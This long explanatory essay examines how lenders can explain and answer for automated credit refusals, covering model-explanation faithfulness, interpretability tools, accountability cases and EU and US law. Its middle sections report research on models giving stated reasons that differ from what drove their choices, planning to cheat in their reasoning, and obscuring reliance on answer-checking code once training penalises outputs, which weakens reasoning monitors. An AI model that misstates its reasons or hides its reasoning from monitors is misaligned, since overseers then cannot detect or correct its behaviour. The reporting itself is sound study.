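Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A. Each d is A's level on one attribute minus B's, with low, medium and high counted as −1, 0 and 1. Each β is the weight that the attribute appears to carry in that model's choices, and β₀ captures any general preference for the option labelled A.

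Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.3 for adherence, 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for durability, and β₀ is 0. Drug A is one level better than Drug B on efficacy and durability, one level worse on adherence, and two levels worse on safety. The contributions are +1.2, +0.4, −0.3 and −2.0, which add up to −0.7. The probability of choosing A is about 33%, so the formula predicts B. Safety is the main driver because it contributes most towards B. If the model chooses B but names adherence as its reason, its stated reason does not match the inferred one.

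On 100 new problems, each shown in several versions, the formulas predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time. The attribute a model named matched the one inferred to drive its choices only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 85% (GPT-5-mini on policy choices, with extra reasoning) to 37% (GPT-5-nano on software choices, without it). Asking the model to score all four attributes in a fresh conversation gave almost the same overall agreement, 61.3%. The models hardly ever named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their reasons were not random.

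The 61% probably understates how good the reasons were. Freedman and Toni define the driver as the attribute that most favours the option the formula predicts. When the formula predicts an option the model didn't choose, a model that names an attribute favouring its actual choice cannot match the driver. If models always name such an attribute, agreement in the correctly predicted cases is about 76% (0.610/0.804). In about a quarter of those cases, the stated reason would still not be the attribute that best accounts for the choice.

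### Reasons that help an observer predict

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use a different standard, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. A separate model saw the description and the answer, then guessed what the first model would answer for a similar person who differed in one or two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

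The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of the 30 points that were missing, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictor models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and it was positive for all 18 models. The results were similar when the predictors read the model's reasoning instead of the explanation it wrote for users. Explanations from another model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

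Some explanations were worse than none. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong guess. This happened about 7% of the time for the leading models and 15% for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue and kill four men, or making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

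Most of the errors had more ordinary causes than the hidden social bias that example suggests. When the models predicted income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the two people differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models mostly seem to have struggled to describe how they used the most relevant facts.

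Stated reasons can be useful on average but unreliable in a single case, because the average combines explanations that help with others that harm. Suppose an observer predicts 70 out of 100 decisions correctly without explanations. The explanations correct 15 of the 30 wrong predictions but make 6 of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rises to 79%, but nothing in the text shows which six explanations misled the observer. An auditor who reads thousands of stated reasons can learn a good deal about what the model tends to use, but Nadia has only one reason, which may be misleading.

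The average gain also depends on which questions are tested. Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to questions they had selected because a hint had changed the model's answer. On these, the explanations had a negative gain, −8% for one model and −19% for the other, although the first figure could be due to chance. Stated reasons therefore seem least useful when they omit something that influenced the answer, and auditors need them most in those cases.

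### Training can hide the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that a leading model often stated plainly in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on a task, and that a second model was very effective at spotting these plans. The paper leaves open whether such reasoning is complete, but treats it as useful evidence.

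A lender could lose this evidence by penalising its reviewing model for what it writes in its reasoning. Suppose further training penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions an applicant's postcode. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring postcodes or by using them without mentioning them, and the lender cannot tell from the text which has happened. The lender should leave the reasoning out of the scoring and change the postcodes in the files to test whether they affect the model's decisions.

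A model's reasoning may become less informative even when training doesn't penalize it directly. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT research note* describes small experiments from 2025 that penalized only the final output. In one, the model had to find the largest island in a grid. Early in training, its reasoning mentioned that the answer-checking code gave the answer as 7. Later, the model reasoned through the grid without mentioning the code. One explanation is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training that changes one can also change the other.

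Developers can also take a long time to notice that training has affected the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function, which scores a model during training. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone found it. A lender that buys a model should ask the supplier whether the reasoning was scored at any point in training and how the supplier checked.

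### What engineers can read inside a network

Each layer of a network produces numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, the activations differ for every input. They contain everything the later layers use, so they might show what the model responded to even when its stated reason does not. But they are hard to interpret, because a single number may be high for unrelated things such as late payments, French verbs and the colour red.

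A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite these lists in readable terms. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and expresses each list of activations, a, as a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the amount of that pattern present, which is zero for nearly all of them. In the basic version, training minimises

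‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where â is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, and the second, whose strength is set by λ, penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a label. If one feature is strong whenever a file mentions a recent change of job, they might call it "new job".

The label is only a guess, and the dictionary also has faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, lists features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The method builds on decades of work on sparse codes, and by mid-2024 researchers had used it on models with billions of parameters.

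Circuit tracing tries to show how features lead to an output. In one common form, researchers replace parts of the network with a substitute built from readable features, run one input through it, and record how much each feature raises or lowers the features in later layers. The result is a diagram of the main routes from input to output. For Nadia's file, it might show a "new job" feature strengthening an "unstable income" feature, which makes the word "refuse" more likely. The diagram describes the substitute, so researchers have to check it by suppressing a feature in the original network and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

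### Do these tools help predict behaviour?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools that read a model's activations help explain its ordinary behaviour. The researchers built CHIVE, an automated procedure that looks for odd behaviour in a model and finds its causes by editing the prompt. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, then an investigating model picks out an unexpected behaviour and runs 10 to 15 experiments on it.

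In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B described code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Half the edits had changed it by 50 points or more, and half by 15 or less. In some runs, the predictor could also use one of three tools:

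- a sparse autoencoder, which listed the strongest features at chosen words
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences

None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the predictor's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. All of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The result was the same for a second model and with predictors from two other companies. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight, without success.

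The tools usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. For Nadia, the output might include "recent job change", which is already in the file, and "refusal", which is already in the decision, but it would not show that the job change led to the refusal.

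The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden behaviour. In one test, the model had to keep a word secret, and an auditor could find the word by looking for concepts that were active inside the model but appeared nowhere in the conversation. This does not work for ordinary behaviour, because the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as the name of a function or the start date of a job.

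The study covers only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can explain, and a lender doesn't need the tools for these because it can make the edit and run the model. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model. The predictors could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues did not test circuit tracing, which is meant to supply the connections that were missing. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done, because some edits may have effects that no one can predict without trying them.

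The experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved on new kinds of case, roughly matching Opus 4.8. But when the researchers trained two small models on each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. This is evidence against Mayne and colleagues' suggestion that models have special knowledge of themselves, although the two studies measured different things. Training a model to write better explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

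### Where looking inside has helped

The best evidence for these tools comes from hidden behaviours that were deliberately trained into a model. For example, a lender might worry that a supplier had trained a model to favour customers of a partner company. Editing files would reveal this only if somebody thought to test for it, while a tool that reads activations might show the partner's name even when no document mentioned it.

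Developers have also used the tools to find faults in real models. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. A natural-language autoencoder helped the model's developers trace this to training data in which they had translated prompts into English but not the responses. Editing the prompt could not have revealed that cause. But when Karvonen and colleagues described this and three similar cases to older Claude models, the models named the right cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tools may therefore be more useful for choosing between explanations than for thinking of them, although they failed to choose correctly in the CHIVE test.

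A simpler method, the probe, is already in everyday use. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one thing, such as a dangerous request, from a model's activations. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentions putting probes into production, which is complex because probes affect many parts of the system. A lender with access to its model's activations could use a probe to flag files in which the model seems to have inferred an applicant's ethnicity from a name and address. A flag would give the auditor a reason to change the name and address and run the file again, since the flag alone would not show that ethnicity had influenced the decision.

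## What happens to accountability when a component cannot be explained?

A language model refused Nadia's second application, and nobody can be sure that its stated reason is the real one. She can still complain, and somebody at the lender still has to answer her. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

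Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition also fits a lender. It requires more than transparency. If a lender only publishes its rules on a website, nobody in particular has to examine them or can demand a better answer. It must also be possible for the forum's conclusion to have consequences for the lender, though these need not be formal penalties. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but may still secure compensation.

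The actor has to be a person or an organisation, so a clerk who tells Nadia "the system declined you" has not told her who is accountable.

### What each party loses

Opacity mainly damages the first step, the explanation. Nadia needs an explanation to know what to dispute, since proving that she earned $3,800 a month would not have changed her first refusal. The clerk could have questioned the link to her former flatmate, but the file on the screen did not show it. An auditor who finds that the override refuses too many honest people has to decide whether to blame the supplier of the fraud detector or the manager who chose the 0.90 cut-off, which is hard if nobody knows why the detector gives shared accounts such high scores.

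An unexplainable component can keep a legislature from knowing whether its policy is being followed. Suppose the law forbids lenders to penalise people for being divorced. If divorced people more often share an account with someone they no longer live with, the fraud detector may be penalising them for this without the legislature or the lender knowing.

Strandburg argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the debate has focused too much on explaining decisions to the people they are about. In large decision systems, some people set the goals, others turn the goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria or review the results. In government, the public ultimately sets the goals, often through a legislature. All these people rely on explanations from one another, and an inscrutable model obstructs every one of those exchanges. The model also makes it harder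 to judge whether the criteria will suit unusual cases. The lender's fraud investigators may know that flatmates often forget to close a joint account, but they can't warn the engineers about a pattern that neither group can see in the model.

Strandburg does not reject all use of such models. Like Kroll, Strandburg values evidence about how people designed, tested and used a model, which can serve many of the purposes that explanations of rules have traditionally served.

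### Many hands

Even without an opaque component, a forum may struggle to find the right person to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Policies pass through committees and across desks, and the people who started them leave before anyone sees the results. An organisation can end up acting on traditions and decisions that no one still there started.

According to Bovens, a forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. He considers individual accountability the fairest, but it requires knowing who did what. In the lender's pipeline, the contributors include a supplier's engineers, the manager who set the cut-off and whoever approved the letter model. If the auditor can't separate their contributions, the forum can still hold the lender to account as a company. A court can order the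 lender to compensate Nadia without knowing which component failed, but the lender still won't know how to fix the fault.

Computers made it harder to hold people accountable long before machine learning became common. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, recalls four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in the 1990s: many people build each system, people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and developers refuse to answer for their products. De Laat adds opacity as a fifth. Opacity strengthens some of the others, since an organisation can more easily blame a computer when nobody can show what the computer did.

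### When secrecy suits the decision-maker

Some automated decision systems are opaque because the organisations that run them choose to keep them secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this choice using the economic idea of an agent, who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and may have different interests. They treat public bodies, and to varying degrees private firms, as agents of the public. These agents say they keep their systems secret to stop people gaming them or to protect trade secrets. Both reasons can be genuine, but secrecy also hides choices that benefit the agent and harm the public.

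An override can benefit the lender at the expense of honest applicants. By the lender's own figures, it earns $4 per $100 lent when a borrower repays and loses $46 when one defaults. If a fraudster costs it as much as a defaulter, then on loans of $100, an override that turns away ten honest applicants to stop one fraudster costs the lender $40 and saves it $46, while ten people go without a loan. As long as the override is secret, nobody outside the lender can ask whether that trade is acceptable.

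Cofone and Strandburg would start with the system's error profile, which shows how often the system is wrong in each direction and how the errors fall on different groups. A lender can publish this profile without helping fraudsters or competitors. If the errors mostly hurt applicants, or hurt one group far more than another, the lender would have to justify the pattern or disclose more about the system.

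The proposal is hard to apply in lending, because a lender rarely learns which of the people it refused were honest. It would have to investigate a random sample of its refusals. The premise is also disputable for private firms, whose managers would say they act for shareholders. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the model, so it works for a neural network as well as for a secret rule.

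### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score that neither they nor the district could check. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the method. A private company, SAS, compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. A teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99 therefore got different ratings, although an expert witness saw no meaningful difference between them.

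The district wanted at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, but only 20% to 25% did in each of three years. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district admitted that it did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access than a teacher would get. Each score also depended on other teachers' data, so one mistake could affect everyone's scores. Correcting a mistake meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's report.

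The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, Education Week (2017) reports. The Houston court compared them with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An earlier court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the evidence themselves. The Houston court thought the teachers had the same right and let their claim of unfair procedure go forward. It did not order SAS to reveal its software. It said that if a public body cannot combine a secret algorithm with a fair procedure, the remedy is to drop the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

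The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

Opacity clearly did break accountability in Houston, and it arose largely from secrecy. Disclosure would have fixed only part of the problem, because a teacher could have checked every step of a correctly calculated but misleading score and still lost her job. The court used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had followed its own method correctly with the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching, because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

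### The Dutch childcare benefits

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that officials were not told why an application had scored high. They therefore could not judge whether the suspicion of a family was justified.

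The worst harm came afterwards, when the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's reading of the law until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

If officials had been able to see what influenced the scores, somebody might have challenged the use of nationality much sooner. But the size of the demands came from a rule that any official could have stated in a sentence, not from the model. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies that did not use the model.

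### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, had no opaque model. It looked for welfare recipients who might have been overpaid since 2010. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

A hypothetical student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other sixteen. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. She truthfully reports no income while on the benefit, so she is owed the full amount. But averaging her yearly income of $13,000 over all 26 fortnights gives $500 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have been $175 lower each fortnight, so she appears to owe $2,800 for the sixteen fortnights.

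Income averaging was especially likely to produce errors for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry. Anyone who understood the calculation could have predicted such errors. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. Under Robodebt, they planned to apply it to more than 850,000 cases. The government eventually agreed to refund about 430,000 debts, worth more than $720 million.

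Forums did examine the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases and that several oversight bodies made inquiries. The scheme still ran until 2019. Each tribunal ruling settled one person's debt, and the government could keep using the same method on everyone else.

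Officials did conceal Robodebt's lack of a legal basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep it from coming to light. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concluded in 2026 that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled the Ombudsman in 2017 and the other a partner department in 2015, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an Australian member of parliament. There was too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. SBS News's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the minister who started the scheme had not realised that the advice was misleading, and that the investigators attributed this to failings in the departments,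 so responsibility in this case was spread among many people rather than between people and a machine.

The inquiry's recommendations fit this diagnosis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts see the rules. To make a forum's judgement have more effect, it also recommended that senior officials be told about important tribunal rulings, that the new tribunal publish such rulings, and that agency heads remain open to discipline after they leave.

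Opacity therefore explains most of what went wrong in Houston. In the Dutch case, it explains the biased selection of families but not the sums they had to repay. It explains little of Robodebt, where people could see the flaw but lacked the power to stop it. A readable model would help Nadia only if someone had to consider her objection when she found the mistake.

### Is disclosure necessary, or enough?

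*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing a system's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. It is often insufficient because most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code alone. With machine learning, the code may show only how the model learned, not the rule it learned. Even with the code, Nadia would have no proof that the lender had used the published rule in her case.

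Randomness also makes accountability harder. An official running a visa lottery could rerun a fair program until a friend won, then publish the code and the last result, and neither would reveal the cheating.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because a lender can prove that it followed its rules without revealing them. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from its rule. Nobody can read the rule from the string, and the lender cannot later swap in a different rule that matches it. After a decision, the lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule gives this result for this applicant and reveals nothing else about the rule. Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity. It means that the lender fixed its rule before it knew who would apply, used the same rule for everyone, and can reproduce each decision,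 and that no interested party controlled any random choices.

In principle, these proofs work for a neural network as well as for a simple rule. They would reassure Nadia that nobody had singled her out. But Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistently applied rule can still be bad. Robodebt's averaging could have passed such a test, because a program can apply the same faulty calculation to every recipient and reproduce it on demand.

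Vaassen (2022) raises a different objection in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*. In Vaassen's example, all applications for government jobs go through one algorithm, which is fair and more reliable than any panel of people. Applicants still don't know whether to study, gain experience or find better referees, so they cannot plan their careers. Vaassen considers this a harm in itself, because people need to know what affects the important decisions in their lives to shape those lives. Nadia would not learn from a proof of procedural regularity that she should close the shared account.

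Vaassen has a modest explanation in mind. A person can know that turning a switch makes the music louder without knowing how the amplifier works. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation would be enough for Nadia.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that this sort of explanation frees people. Suppose a child-protection algorithm tells parents that they can keep their child if they move house or start treatment. They learn how to get what they want, but they have to take the advice on trust, and the state gains more control over their lives. The explanation also presents the outcome as something for the parents to fix, without showing them whether the standard is reasonable. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system in terms the public can understand, including how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for that.

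Vaassen's argument survives Pamuk's objection, because Nadia can use practical advice and still object to the rule behind it. But the objection shows why she needs two answers. One is what to do next, which is to close the account. The other is whether the lender should refuse people over a former flatmate's account, and a regulator is better placed to pursue that policy question. De Laat would likewise give full access only to oversight bodies, since publishing everything could expose private data and help people game the system.

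### Does a human reviewer restore accountability?

Organisations often respond to these problems by adding a person as the final reviewer. Unlike a model, a person can listen to Nadia, give reasons and face consequences. But the reviewer must be able to change the decision. Houston's school district argued that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. The court replied that, given the district's target for removing low-scoring teachers, it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score.

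Reviewers who are free to disagree also have to notice when the model is wrong, and making the model easier to read does not reliably help them. In experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. Those who saw the two-feature model's calculation were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the calculation did not help people follow the model when it was right, and it made them worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

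That result weakens the hope that a simple model will make the clerk a better safeguard. But the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a trained clerk with time to study one model might do better.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People seem to add most when they are better at the task than the AI, probably because they can then tell when to overrule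 it. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no clear difference to how well the two did together.

A reviewer can make decisions less accurate overall and still be able to point to mistakes they caught. Suppose a model decides 90 out of 100 cases correctly. If a clerk corrects 4 of the 10 errors but also reverses 7 of the correct decisions, only 87 are right.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how people work with current models. They also measure performance, not accountability. A lender might reasonably accept a few more errors so that a clerk can hear about a medical emergency missing from the data. But it should not assume the clerk will catch the model's mistakes.

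Language models create a further risk because their explanations are fluent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, since both gave them something to check. Nadia's clerk would probably find it more useful to see the payslips next to the extracted income than to read a paragraph about why the income is too low.

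### Blame without control

A reviewer who cannot catch errors can still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer's name is on the decision, so when it turns out badly, the reviewer looks responsible for what the rest of the pipeline did.

Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that a person can fairly carry that responsibility only if they understand how the system reaches its decisions, they can intervene effectively, and responsibility can be traced afterwards. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, but the lender's clerk shows why each condition matters. The clerk cannot see the fraud score, so the refusal makes no sense to them. If the software doesn't let the clerk lift the override, understanding it would not help.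 If the log records only "reviewed by clerk", an investigator can't tell that the fraud score was missing from the screen.

Incentives can stop the clerk from exercising control even where the software allows it. A clerk who approves a fraudster can be blamed for a visible loss, but if the clerk upholds the refusal of an honest applicant, the lender will probably never find out. A sensible clerk will therefore uphold nearly every refusal, and the lender can then cite the low reversal rate as evidence that its model works well. The lender decides how long the clerk has for each file, what the screen shows and whether a reversal counts against the person who made it. When a review fails, the forum should first question whoever made those choices.

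## What does the law require to be explained?

Laws on automated decisions rarely require an organisation to explain its whole pipeline. Most apply the duty to explain to something narrower, such as a decision that no person took part in, a refusal of credit, or the output of a certain kind of tool, so the duty may not cover the component that decided the case. Nadia's two refusals show where this happens, because a secret fraud override caused the first and a language model caused the second. Her lender is in the United States, but what it must explain to her would be different under European or Canadian law.

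### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even when an exception applies, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

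In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. Without this rule, a company that sells scores could argue that it never makes decisions, and a lender that buys them could say it doesn't know how the seller calculates them.

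The same reasoning probably covers Nadia's fraud score. If an outside supplier calculated the 0.93 and sent it to the lender, the supplier would owe her an explanation, because the override followed the score automatically. If the lender ran the detector itself, the lender would owe it.

A second case dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested telling the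 customer how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The lender could give Nadia a short, honest explanation of her first refusal: it scored the activity on her shared account for fraud and would have approved the loan without that account. The letter about her income fails the test because it describes a procedure the lender did not apply. The lender could ask an authority or court to let it withhold the 0.90 cut-off as a trade secret. EU countries can also restrict access rights by law to prevent crime, so she might not get the full explanation.

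Her second refusal is harder to explain, because a language model made the decision. The lender could follow the Court's suggestion by changing her job dates, running the model again and reporting the result. A court might still find that a few such tests do not adequately describe the procedure.

These duties weaken when a person takes part in the decision. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender has an incentive to add a clerk, even if the clerk's review contributes little. The SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic, because Article 22 can still apply when the lender relies heavily on the score.

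#### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Member state governments have resisted. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement by a network of digital rights groups, reports that the Council's first compromise text dropped the change. A second text in April brought back a milder version. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that this version keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but clarifies when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A lender, for example, would not have to show that only a computer could have made the decision.

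This text was still being negotiated and was not yet law. If adopted, it would let the lender refuse Nadia more easily without involving a clerk, but she would keep her right under Article 15 to learn the logic behind the decision. EDRi remains worried about other parts of the package that affect transparency and how people exercise their rights.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems according to the risk they pose. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes hiring, public benefits and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Three of its articles concern explanation, each for a different audience.

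- Article 13 requires the supplier to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must also provide instructions.
- Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Its design must let them understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.
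- Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that made it. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a clerk makes the final decision based on a system's output, which is the situation where the GDPR's protection is weakest. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

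An amendment in 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old loan-default model for years without Articles 13 and 14 applying to it.

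According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and did not change the Act's general start date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so judging by the Act's structure, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not yet apply. It could also invoke the exemption for older systems. An applicant who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 should expect a dispute.

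Even once all the articles apply, they would do little to help Nadia with her first refusal. The Act's entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The default model is covered, but it would not have refused her, so an accurate explanation of its role would not help her. She would do better only if a court treated the pipeline as one system. The language model that refused her second application judges creditworthiness directly, so the lender would have to tell her its role and the main elements of the decision.

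### Refusals of credit in the United States

US law took a different approach decades before machine learning became common in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles anyone refused credit to a statement of specific reasons, whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

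The regulation rules out two easy answers. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards, or that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds more detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal one.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
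- If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The rule on automatic refusals closely fits Nadia's first case. Her lender has to name what triggered the override, so the letter about her income breaks the law, even if its wording is standard. "Fraud score too high" would probably fail too, because it resembles the forbidden answer about a qualifying score. "Activity on a jointly held account" might pass. But the lender need not say how the factor counted, so Nadia might not realise from that phrase that closing the account would help. US law gives her a more definite right to a true reason than the AI Act does, but no right to a counterfactual explanation.

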